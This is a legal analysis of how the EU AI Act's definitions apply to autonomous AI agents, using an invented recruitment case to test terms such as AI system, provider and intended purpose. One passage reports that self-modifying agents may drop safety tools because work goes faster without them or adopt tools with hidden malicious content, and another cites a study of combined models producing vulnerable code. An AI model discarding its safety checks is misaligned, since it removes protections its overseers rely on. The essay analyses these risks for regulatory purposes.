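# Whether the Definitions in AI Law Fit Autonomous Agents

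## What AI agents do and how the EU AI Act is built

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. *AI Act*, the European Commission's official overview, describes it as the world's first comprehensive legal framework for AI. Like most product regulation, it relies on defined terms. Duties fall on whoever counts as the "provider" or "deployer" of an "AI system" and depend on the system's "intended purpose", and many take effect when the system goes on the market.

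An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with software tools, with little human approval between steps. Companies now use agents for customer service, bookkeeping, recruitment and programming. Because an agent chooses its steps as it works, and may start other agents or write itself new tools, lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act's terms still identify the right things, people, uses and moments. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the existing definitions are sufficient, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

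### How an agent works

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot open a file or send an email by itself. The software around it, known as the scaffold, gives it a list of tools for tasks such as searching the web, running a command or writing to a calendar, with a description of each tool. When the model's reply contains a request to use a tool, the scaffold runs the tool and passes the result back to the model.

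Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the cycle in the documentation for its agent software. The model receives the user's request together with standing instructions, the tool list and the conversation so far. It replies with text, tool requests, or both. The scaffold carries out the requests, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again. The cycle ends when a reply contains no tool request. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same loop for its Copilot command-line agent, so more than one vendor uses this design.

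In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks in one line for the failing tests in one file of a program to be fixed. The model first asks to run the tests, and three fail. It then asks for the file and its tests, edits the file, reruns the tests, which now pass, and reports the fix in a plain sentence. Nobody wrote this sequence of steps, and a different first test result would have led to a different next step. Harder tasks can take dozens of tool calls, and the loop runs until the model stops on its own, unless the developer caps the number of turns or the spending.

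Permissions limit what the agent may do during a task. Whoever configures the scaffold can approve some tools in advance, block others, and choose a mode that determines how often the agent must stop and ask a person. One mode skips almost all such requests, and Anthropic advises developers to use it only in isolated environments. When a tool call is refused, the model receives the refusal like any other tool result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not continue.

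Agents can have both short-term and long-term memory. Within a session, everything accumulates in the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. When the window fills up, the scaffold replaces the older text with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. An agent can also keep files on its user's preferences, corrections and past decisions, and consult them on later jobs. After six months in one firm, an agent may therefore be acting on material that its vendor has never seen.

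The model can also delegate parts of its task to subagents, which are agents it starts while running. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model compares the task with short descriptions of the available subagents and delegates when one fits, writing the subagent's brief itself. The subagent normally starts without the earlier conversation, works in its own context and returns only its final report. By default, it inherits the main agent's permission mode and most of its tools. Subagents can start their own subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation and 20 at a time, with no limit on the total over a session.

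AI agents can work in large teams. In 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. The only human mathematical input was occasional remarks from one researcher, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The agents used a shared map of the project to choose which intermediate theorems to attempt next.

Agents can also write their own tools. In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) began with an agent that could only type commands into a computer's command line. They added instructions on how to make a tool, by which they meant any script the agent could run, and a short message after every step that prompted the model to consider whether a new tool would help. They left the loop and the model unchanged. The agent wrote itself a file editor that reported whether each edit had worked, which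 the standard command does not do. It also wrote a program to read the file format of library catalogue records for a problem that involved them. On a benchmark of 500 software problems, the tool-writing agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 75.4%, against 70.6% for the same scaffold without tool-writing, and the average cost rose from 56 to 68 cents a problem. The gain is modest, but the result matters for the law because a few paragraphs of instructions were enough to turn a product with a fixed set of functions into one without.

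Some of the additions that agents write for themselves remain in use after the run that produced them. Claude Code, for example, has a command for checking that a program works. If the agent has to find out for itself how to build and run the program, it records what worked in a file that later runs and other agents follow. Anthropic explains that this file can replace the procedure that came with the product. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, describes the hazards of accumulating such tools. An agent may adopt a tool with something malicious hidden in it, or drop a safety tool because work goes faster without it. Tools that are each safe alone may also be dangerous in combination, which testing each tool separately would miss.

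Four traits of AI agents matter for the law. An agent chooses its own steps, starts other agents, changes its own tools, and acts in systems that belong to other organisations. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows how common the last trait has become. In its catalogue of business agents, a recruitment agent uses applicant-tracking software, calendars and email, and a finance agent accesses banking systems and can trigger payments. Such agents make changes in systems that neither their makers nor their users control.

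Nannini and colleagues would not give all four traits equal weight. They argue that most agents share the same tool-calling design, so an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the outside actions it takes and the people whose rights those actions affect. On that view, it makes no legal difference whether one agent or thirty did the work, as long as the same things happened to the same people. The view is attractive for deciding which laws apply, but it helps less with deciding who owes the duties and when, because the Act ties those questions to the idea of a product.

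### The product-safety pattern

The AI Act takes its structure from EU product-safety law, which also covers machinery. For example, a forklift manufacturer designs a truck, states in the manual what it is for and how much it can lift, checks it against the legal safety requirements, fixes the CE mark to it and sells it. Apart from wear, the truck in the buyer's warehouse is the same as the one the manufacturer checked. If someone rebuilds it into something else, the check has to be repeated. If it proves dangerous, the authorities can have it taken off the market.

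The AI Act has the same parts. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) reproduces the Act's definitions with the latest changes marked, and they include CE marking, withdrawal, recall and monitoring after sale. The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring. High-risk AI systems, the next level down, have the strictest product duties because of their intended use. Some are safety parts of products that EU law already regulates (Annex I). Others serve a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as scoring exams, assessing creditworthiness or, in the Commission's example, sorting CVs for recruitment. Certain other systems have only transparency duties, and the rest have almost none.

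Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must manage its risks, ensure the quality of its data, build in record-keeping and human oversight, and make it accurate and secure. The provider must then demonstrate all this in a conformity assessment before release. The Act also regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, separately from the systems that companies build on them. When one firm's agent runs on another firm's model, the Act therefore regulates both the agent and the model, and each firm is responsible for its own part.

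The EU AI Act assumes that an AI system has a known maker, a stated use and a moment of release, and that it is finished and checked before then. The Act's defined terms reflect these assumptions. The "AI system" is the product, the "provider" is its maker, and the "deployer" is the business or public body that uses it. The "intended purpose" is the stated use, and a "substantial modification" is a change big enough to require a new check. "Placing on the market" is the first release, while "putting into service" covers a system that goes straight to its first user or that its maker uses in-house.

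An AI agent can start other agents and make new tools for itself when a task calls for them. Nannini and colleagues report that legal scholars think systems that adapt and delegate strain the Act's assumptions of discrete artefacts, static risk profiles and fixed roles. This does not establish that the Act's terms fail for agents. Product law has long dealt with machines that their owners alter and with parts from several suppliers, so each term needs to be tested separately.

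### What applies in December 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. The European Parliament and the Council changed the later stages through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which they signed on 8 July 2026 and which entered into force on 27 July. It mainly postpones the duties for high-risk systems. One reason was a shortage of technical standards, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, explains. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching requirement. The Commission requested these standards from the European standards bodies in May 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management.

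The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes the amendment into account.

| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definitions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement by national authorities and at EU level |
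| 2 December 2026 | A ninth prohibition, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems with a use on the Annex III list, recruitment included |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products under Annex I |

As of December 2026, the definitions are binding law, but the heaviest duties that depend on them will not apply for another year or more. Enforcement of the other duties has begun. Since 2 August, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, has been able to take enforcement action against the companies that provide them. The amendment, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, also sets out a procedure for the AI Office to find other operators within its remit in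 breach and fine them.

The legislators gave agents a little attention in the amendment. A new annex lists codes for the kinds of AI that independent testing bodies may apply to assess, and one code covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". The Act still does not define an agent. In Article 3, which contains the definitions, the legislators rewrote "safety component" and added two categories of company size, but they did not change the 2024 wording of "AI system", "provider", "deployer" or the other terms at issue.

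### The hiring example

A single case makes the definitions easier to test. This one is invented, though existing agents can do everything in it.

A logistics firm with 40 employees licenses a general office agent from a software vendor. The vendor built the agent on a general-purpose AI model that it buys from a third company. On its sales page and in its manual, the vendor promises help with email, documents, scheduling and research, and neither mentions recruitment nor rules it out. On Monday the firm's operations manager types a single instruction telling the agent to fill the warehouse vacancy by Friday.

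The agent starts three subagents. One writes an advert and posts it on an outside job board, and 120 people apply. Another ranks the applicants with a scoring tool the agent wrote itself, a short script that awards points for a forklift licence, for years in similar work and for living near the warehouse, and deducts points for gaps in employment. Nobody at the vendor or the firm asked for the script or chose the criteria. The agent saves the script for the next vacancy. The third subagent emails invitations to the ten applicants with the highest scores and books them into the manager's calendar. She approved email and calendar access when she set the agent up, so she gets no request for permission. By Friday she has met the ten and hired one of them, having seen the shortlist but not the script.

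Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use, and Nannini and colleagues place recruitment agents under point 4(a) of Annex III. If that Friday fell in December 2026, the high-risk duties would not yet apply to anyone in the story. They could apply from 2 December 2027, but the amended Article 111 makes an exception for systems already on the market by that date. Outside the public sector, such systems come under the high-risk rules only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". The vendor's agent might qualify for the exception and then write itself another scoring script in 2028, which would raise the question of whether the new script was such a change.

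## Whether an agent and its subagents are one AI system or several

The hiring example involves a main agent, three subagents, a script and a language model that the vendor buys from another company. The AI Act attaches its product duties to the "AI system", so one has to group these components into systems before determining who has which duties. It is easy to show that an agent is an AI system, but harder to say how many systems there are when one agent starts three others. The Commission has so far answered that question only in a draft.

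### Why an agent is an AI system

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break the definition in Article 3(1) into seven elements. An AI system must be "machine-based" and "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", and it "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". It has "explicit or implicit objectives" and infers "from the input it receives, how to generate outputs such as predictions ...". Those outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments". The guidelines are final but not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority.

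An agent is software running on computers, so it is machine-based. The Commission sets a low bar for autonomy: a system passes if it can produce an output that no person controlled by hand or specified exactly. An email spam filter is one of its examples of an AI system. An agent that fills a vacancy from a one-line instruction far exceeds that bar and is close to running with no human involvement. Adaptiveness is optional because the definition uses the word "may". The office agent's model does not learn from the firm's work, but the files the agent saves do change its behaviour. Article 3(1) does not require anyone to decide whether that counts as self-learning.

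The objectives in the definition can be implicit, and the Commission accepts that they may arise from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment. A system can therefore have an objective that no person wrote down, which matters for subagents.

Inference separates AI systems from ordinary software. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons", and the Commission's examples of excluded software include standard spreadsheets and database filters. A language model that chooses its next tool call based on the last result clearly infers. The scoring script is an odder case because it only does fixed arithmetic. If the operations manager had put the same rules in a spreadsheet, they would have been outside the definition.

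But the agent, not a natural person, defined the rules in the script, and recital 12 describes AI systems as able "to derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", which fairly describes what happened on Monday. The better reading is that the script alone is not an AI system and that the agent together with its script is one. The count matters because if a vendor or a court divides the agent into small enough parts, the part that scored 120 people falls outside the Act.

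The remaining element of the definition is outputs, and sending an email or booking a meeting is not obviously a prediction, content, a recommendation or a decision. However, the words "such as" leave that list open. It also helps that a tool request is text that the model generates and the scaffold then carries out. The Commission describes a decision as a fully automated process that produces an outcome in the system's surroundings. In its recruitment example, a suggested candidate is a recommendation while people evaluate it, and becomes a decision once the system applies it automatically. On that account, the agent made a decision about each of the ten people it invited and each of the 110 it did not.

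Actions cause more difficulty under Article 50, which contains the transparency duties. GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, a paper from a research centre on AI governance, argues that online payments and other web requests by agents probably need labels as AI outputs, but concedes that the law is unclear. The Commission has since moved partway towards this view. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 treated exchanges of actions, as well as content, as "interaction" with an AI system, according to Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila. The final version, published in July, contains specific wording on agents, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). This uncertainty does not affect the definition in Article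 3(1), because the software that made a payment can be an AI system whether or not the payment needs a label.

The Commission reaches the same result more directly in its published answer on agents. According to the Commission, an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and an interface, and the interface makes it a system. It says "typically" because people use the term "AI agent" for different things. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for tech sovereignty, gave a compatible answer on 16 April 2026, describing agents as "mainly" having elements of general-purpose AI systems, which are built on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*, MLex). She added that the AI Office was still assessing the new risks.

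Both answers address whether the definition covers agents, and they are right that it does. It covers almost anything that infers, including spam filters, but it does not establish how many systems a company has.

### Where the model ends and the system begins

In the hiring example, the line between an AI model and an AI system is reasonably clear. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many downstream systems. The Act does not define "AI model" on its own. Under Recital 97, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems.

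In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) traced how this vocabulary came about by screening 896 academic papers and collecting more than 80 definitions from governments, standards bodies and other organisations. Most of the official definitions, including the AI Act's, go back to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The OECD's wording became less clear over time, and by 2024 a single OECD document described a model as a component of a system, as a representation of something, and as the policy that selects the system's actions. The OECD said that its definition of an AI system deliberately leaves liability and responsibility aside, but EU legislators then used closely related wording to allocate legal duties.

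Sun and colleagues define the model more narrowly, as the trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. The system is one or more models plus an interface with the outside world and the configuration that connects the parts. They classify an agent that combines a model with memory, planning modules and tools as a system. In the hiring example, the vendor's scaffold, the permissions that the operations manager set, the agent's memory files and the saved script therefore all belong to the system, and the third company's model does not change between Monday and Friday.

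Despite this boundary, the rules on models still take some account of agents. The Commission points out that a model's autonomy or tool use can be the deciding factor when it designates a model as posing systemic risk, which gives the model's provider extra risk-management duties. Those duties include considering how the model behaves when others use it in agents. The third company may therefore have to consider agents in general, even though it knows nothing about the warehouse vacancy.

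The proposed definitions are less useful for counting systems, because Sun and colleagues accept that part of an AI system may itself be an AI system. A subagent would qualify, since it has a model, receives a brief, returns a report and works with its own set of tools. The main agent would also qualify without its subagents, and so would all four together. Sun and colleagues suggest that regulators ask a more practical question, whether something is a separable unit "associated with a distinct actor and a distinct locus of control". The subagents in the hiring example fail that test because one vendor made the software, one firm runs it, and the main agent starts each subagent and receives its report.

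### The argument that nobody gave the subagent a purpose

The test of separate control is a proposal, however, and nothing in Article 3(1) requires it. Someone who treats each subagent as a system of its own can build an argument that removes the ranking subagent from the high-risk rules altogether:

1. A system falls under Annex III only if its intended purpose includes one of the uses listed there.
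2. The intended purpose is the use that the provider intends, as the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation specify it.
3. A provider is a person or an organisation, never a piece of software.
4. The ranking subagent is an AI system in its own right.
5. Its purpose was to rank applicants for a warehouse job. That purpose came from a brief that the main agent wrote and no person read.
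6. So no provider intended the purpose, and the ranking subagent cannot be high-risk.

The legal starting points are sound. The Commission accepts in its draft guidelines on high-risk systems that a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose includes none of the uses listed there. The facts about the brief are also realistic, since Claude Code's main agent writes its subagents' briefs this way.

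The brief a main agent gives a subagent is an objective, so the argument is wrong to call it a purpose. Recital 12 distinguishes a system's objectives from its intended purpose, and the Commission's guidelines on the definition explain the difference with a company's virtual assistant. The assistant's objective might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks. Objectives are internal goals, while the intended purpose concerns where and how people are meant to use the system. "Rank these 120 applicants" is an objective. The main agent can give out any number of such objectives without changing the product's purpose, which is set in the vendor's documents.

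Dozens of agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem for Anthropic. They chose many of their individual goals themselves, but their overall purpose was always clear, and their work ended in one proof. Counting each agent as a separate system would give dozens of systems without a purpose, in a project that clearly had one. The case is easy for the law because a mathematical proof doesn't rank people and one company both made and ran the agents. But it does show that software can choose its own goals while working toward a purpose chosen by people.

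Treating every subagent as a system also leads to absurd results. Because there is no limit on the number of subagents in a session, an afternoon's work in Claude Code could produce hundreds of new "AI systems". Nobody can carry out a conformity assessment in advance on a subagent that is created halfway through a task and stops when it has sent its report. This reading therefore leads either to duties that nobody can perform or to no duties at all, and a court that interprets the Act in light of its aims has good reason to reject it.

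Part of the argument holds even without the claim about subagents. In the hiring example, the vendor's documents do not mention recruitment. If the purpose has to come from those documents, one can still say that nobody at the vendor meant to sell a recruitment tool.

### The draft rule on combined systems

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, can treat several AI systems as a single system for high-risk classification. They do so when the systems form part of a more complex one and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. This expressly includes agentic systems that "coordinate and interact through linked actions", provided that those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

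The Commission says it wants to prevent circumvention. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system with an Annex III use if, for example, it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares work for a person. A vendor could exploit this by splitting a recruitment tool into one part that copies CVs into a table, another that looks for licences, a third that adds up points and a fourth that sends emails, then claiming the exemption for each. Under the draft, the parts lose their exemptions if the overall configuration influences key aspects of the decision. Genuinely separable functions that do not feed into the assessment of an individual case can still qualify.

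This rules out the claim that the ranking subagent stands alone. The draft's paragraph on combined systems settles what to classify, but it doesn't cover responsibility or settle who counts as the provider of the combination. Some summaries go further than the draft does. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's briefing, states that "Responsibility sits across the full system". The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility passes along the chain of suppliers.

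Under the draft rule, joint outputs are enough to make several agents one system, but that system is high-risk only if its configuration is intended for an Annex III use. If three subagents jointly decide who gets an interview, for example, the draft treats them as one system, and its high-risk status then depends on what the provider intended. A vendor that never thought about recruitment gains nothing from splitting its agent into parts, but it can still deny that it intended this use. The Commission's answer to that denial, in paragraph 12 of the general part of the draft, depends on how broadly the vendor advertised the product.

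The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not be binding, although national authorities are likely to start from it. The Commission extended the consultation from 23 June to 23 July and has said it will adopt the final text by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy. The paragraph on combined systems could still change, but it would be surprising if the Commission dropped the idea behind it, because without such a rule any vendor could avoid the high-risk duties by dividing its software.

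### Agents that belong to different organisations

The Commission's draft rule applies to systems that "form part of a more complex AI system". That condition is easy to meet within one vendor's product but much harder to apply when agents from different companies interact, as they increasingly do through shared protocols such as Google's Agent2Agent. Nugteren focuses on these interactions and sets aside delegation under a single provider's control, where one company can see everything. She welcomes the rule but objects that it covers only configurations with a single high-risk purpose. When agents under separate control interact, there may be no such configuration to classify, and the risk may come from the interaction alone.

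Her most striking evidence is a 2024 experiment with two models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B. Used together, they produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with less than 3% when used separately. The result supports the general point that testing each part of a system separately is not enough to test the whole. It is weaker evidence about agents that meet by chance, because the study concerned adversaries who deliberately combine models to cause harm.

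Suppose that, in the hiring example, the job board runs its own agent, which shortens every application to five lines before passing it on, and the summaries leave out foreign forklift licences. The logistics firm's agent then gives applicants with those licences low scores. Neither agent has malfunctioned, and together they have excluded a group of qualified people. Their joint outputs influenced decisions about individuals, as the draft rule requires. But neither company configured the two agents to work as a pair, and neither has documented what the pair is for.

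It is more sensible to treat these as two systems. They have different makers and operators, and neither company can change the other's software, so they are clearly two systems under the test that Sun and colleagues propose. A single system would need one technical file and one conformity assessment, and nobody could prepare them.

If there are two systems, each company may have duties concerning the other's. Article 72(2) of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse interactions with other AI systems when they monitor their products after sale. Nugteren objects that each provider sees only its own side and has no channel for sharing what it finds. Providers of general-purpose models also report serious incidents to the AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report them to national authorities, so a failure involving both a model and a high-risk system may never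 be reported in full to one authority.

Finding the agent at fault is difficult even with good records. Nugteren cites a 2025 experiment in which the best automated method identified the agent responsible for a failed task 53.5% of the time, and the exact step 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and were unsure about 15 to 30% of them. Today's models would probably do better, but the investigators had complete logs, which neither the job board nor the logistics firm would have in a dispute.

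These gaps are in the duties that follow from the definition, so a different definition of "AI system" would not fill them. The remaining difficulty is with agents that are not high-risk on their own. Article 72 does not require their providers to look at interactions, so nobody may be responsible for examining a harmful combination of two ordinary agents. The problem is less serious in recruitment, because a tool that its maker sells for condensing job applications is probably within Annex III already, and under the draft a preparatory function loses its exemption if it feeds into the assessment of an individual. It is more serious for general tools, such as a translation or email agent that happens to handle applications among thousands of other messages.

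### How many systems filled the warehouse vacancy

In the original example, which has no agent at the job board, the main agent and its three subagents are one AI system. They and the scoring script come from one vendor's product, run under one firm's control and lead to one result, the list of people who get an interview. The calendar subagent is the easiest to treat as separate, since it only sent invitations after the ranking was finished, but it was part of the same product and acted directly on the ranking. Even if it counted as separable, the main system would still do the ranking, which is the part Annex III covers.

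That count excludes the third company's model, because the Act regulates it as a general-purpose AI model. It also excludes the job board's website, which is another company's product whether or not it contains AI. The vendor's office agent is therefore a single AI system. It ranked 120 job applicants, and whether that makes it high-risk depends on a sales page and a manual that never mention recruitment.

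## Who counts as the provider

The vendor in the hiring example built the office agent and sells it under its own brand, so it starts out as the agent's provider. That role carries the heaviest duties in the AI Act, including the conformity assessment of high-risk systems. But another company usually makes the model, third parties supply some of the tools, and the customer decides what the agent is allowed to access. The Act's definition determines which of them is the provider, and the answer can change later.

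### The conditions in Article 3(3)

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a provider to be "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body". Software is none of these, so an autonomous agent can never be a provider, however much of the work it does. "Other body" probably covers a group with no legal form of its own, such as an open-source project.

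The provider must also develop the system or model, or have it developed. The Act does not define "develop", but commissioning clearly counts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an example in which company B develops a model on behalf of company A, A puts it on the market, and A is the provider. The Commission explains in its published answers that the firm training a model may not be the one in charge of it. Authorities therefore have to ask who was in charge of the training, and contracts are part of the evidence. Both texts concern models, but Article 3(3) uses the same words for systems. If a logistics firm pays a freelancer to build it an agent, the firm has had the agent developed, and the freelancer is not the agent's provider.

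A provider must also release the system or model. Putting a system into service is enough, and this includes a firm's own use, so a firm can be the provider of an agent that has never had a customer. For models, the only form of release in the definition is placing on the market.

Finally, the release must be under the provider's own name or trademark, "whether for payment or free of charge". Terms of service do not change who counts as the provider. Since 4 November 2026, an agent from xAI, the company behind the Grok models, has been able to make phone calls for users in the United States, and xAI's terms make the user solely responsible for them. *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung*, an article on the German law blog Digitalisierung & Recht, compares this with the EU rules, under which a private person who uses such an agent for their own calls has no duties as a deployer, while the provider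 keeps its own duties.

The four conditions leave a small gap. Suppose a reseller puts its own name and logo on an ordinary office agent and sells it. The reseller has developed nothing, and the company that developed the agent has not sold this version under its own name. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) treats anyone who "encapsulates" existing AI software in their own product as a provider. That is right where the reseller builds something around the agent. If the reseller only changes the branding, a regulator would have to argue that it had the branded version developed. That is plausible if the reseller ordered this version, and less so if it bought the agent off the shelf.

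### How the role passes to someone else

For high-risk systems, the legislators closed that gap. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which shows the text as amended in July 2026, lists three ways in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider. The first is putting their name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service (Article 25(1)(a)). For example, a staffing agency becomes the provider if it buys a recruitment agent and offers it to clients as its own product. The agency and the seller can agree by contract to allocate the duties differently. The Act does not attach that option to the other two routes, which are substantially modifying a high-risk system (point b) and changing an ordinary system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk (point c).

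Under Article 25(2), the first provider then stops being the provider "of that specific AI system", but remains the provider of the same product for all its other customers. It must help the new provider. The 2026 amendment made this duty more concrete by requiring the first provider to hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing and validation. The first provider can still protect its trade secrets.

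If the logistics firm in the hiring example became the provider by turning the agent to recruitment, the vendor would owe it documents and access. This duty to cooperate does not apply if the first provider "has clearly specified" that customers are not to change its system into a high-risk one. The vendor cannot rely on that exception because it never ruled out recruitment. A careful vendor will presumably add a sentence to its manual doing so, and the firm would then have to demonstrate the safety of a product whose inner workings it cannot see. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the duty to cooperate only partly solves system providers' dependence on information from further up the supply chain.

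Writers disagree about who would be the provider in a case like the logistics firm's. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which presents a safety test for agents, discusses an employee who uses a general-purpose agent to filter job applications, and places the provider's duties on the company that provides the agent. Digitalisierung & Recht, by contrast, says a firm that uses a general agent to sift and assess applications can itself become the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, likewise treats a company that licenses a general-purpose system and builds a recruiting tool on it as the provider.

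*Boiling the Frog* starts from the rule that the provider is whoever released the system with an intended purpose on the Annex III list, but then assigns that role to a vendor that may never have intended its system for recruitment. The rule supports this conclusion only where the vendor's own documents or advertising cover recruitment.

### What suppliers of tools and components owe

An agent's provider depends on other suppliers. Article 25(4) therefore requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components or processes for that system. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts.

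This works for the third company's model in the hiring example, since the vendor already has a contract for it. It works badly for tools that an agent finds for itself. If the office agent were high-risk, its job board would arguably be a service that a high-risk system uses, but the agent chose the board on Monday afternoon and the vendor had never heard of it. The scoring script is a component with no supplier, so nobody can sign an agreement about it, even though it affects the applicants more than anything the vendor bought.

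CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a summary of two papers by Schnurr for a Brussels think tank, acknowledges that a high-risk provider may be unable to identify every upstream supplier, let alone contract with each one. It recommends passing information along existing contracts, with public disclosure, confidential exchange or disclosure to regulators depending on how sensitive the information is. CERRE's members include Apple and Microsoft, which would gain from lighter paperwork, but the practical difficulty is hard to dispute. For agents, the proposal would cover the vendor's regular suppliers but leave out whatever the agent picks up during a task. A vendor could close most of that gap by limiting a high-risk agent to a list of approved tools, but the agent would lose some of the flexibility that customers pay for.

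Article 25(4) exempts people who publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence, but it expressly excludes general-purpose AI models from the exemption. Read literally, it requires the maker of an openly published model to have a written agreement with every high-risk provider that downloads the model, which no maker could manage. This requirement also fits poorly with the rules on models, which free makers of open-source models without systemic risk from having to give documentation to companies that build on them.

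### When changing a model makes someone its provider

A company that builds an agent sometimes also modifies the model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further) on the company's own documents. The Act does not specify when this makes the company a provider of the model. Under the European Commission's July guidelines (2025), whoever modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

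Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic a computer performs. If training the original model took 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is a third of that, about 3.3 × 10²⁵. Some developers keep their models' training compute secret, so the Commission added fallbacks for modifiers who do not know the figure and cannot estimate it.

| What the modifier knows about the original model | Threshold in operations |
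|---|---|
| It took 10²⁶ operations | about 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Compute unknown, model with systemic risk | about 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Compute unknown, any other general-purpose model | about 3.3 × 10²² |

Under the fallbacks, a company that modifies the same 10²⁶ model faces a threshold ten times lower if the model's maker has not disclosed the compute and nobody can work it out.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below both thresholds. The Commission's guidelines estimate the compute used to train a standard dense large language model as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (word fragments). A model with a trillion parameters trained on about 17 trillion tokens therefore takes roughly 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens, the equivalent of perhaps a thousand books, takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations. The first threshold is around 55,000 times that amount, and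 the second is more than 5,000 times. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

The threshold is easier to reach when a company trains a model on the model's own output. For models with systemic risk, the Commission counts the compute used to generate non-public training data, including data the company discards. If a company has a model attempt a task 100 times and trains on the best ten attempts, all 100 count. Companies that train models specifically to work as agents often generate data this way, so they are the most likely to cross the threshold. A company that crosses it has to document only its own modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the risk-management duties.

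Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, identifies two questions the guidelines leave open. The first is whether several small modifications count together toward the threshold, and Orrick advises companies to keep a running total. The second is who must keep the documentation current when a modification stays below the threshold. By implication, the original model maker is still responsible, but it may not know about the change because the Act does not require the modifier to report it. Orrick recommends that model makers demand such reports by contract.

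A scaffold adds nothing to the total because it doesn't change the model's parameters. The builder of an agent is therefore the provider of an AI system, not of a model. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from another law firm, CMS, reaches the same conclusion about a company that puts a lightly fine-tuned model into a chatbot under its own brand.

As an exception, if a company builds an agent on a model whose maker has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market, and releases the agent in the EU anyway, the Commission treats the company as the model's provider. The company then takes on a model maker's duties, including the copyright policy and training-data summary, even if it never trained or altered the model. Companies therefore have good reason to check a downloaded model's licence for such an exclusion before building on it.

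The Commission's indicative compute test may not suit agents, because a better scaffold can make a model more capable without any training, as it did for Live-SWE-agent. Someone who improves a model this way will never meet the test. That is still the correct legal result, because a scaffold is a separate component and does not modify the model. But the builder of a very powerful general agent therefore has few duties as long as the agent's intended purpose is not high-risk, and the model's maker has the duty to consider dangerous uses in agents.

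### The claim that the two roles collapse

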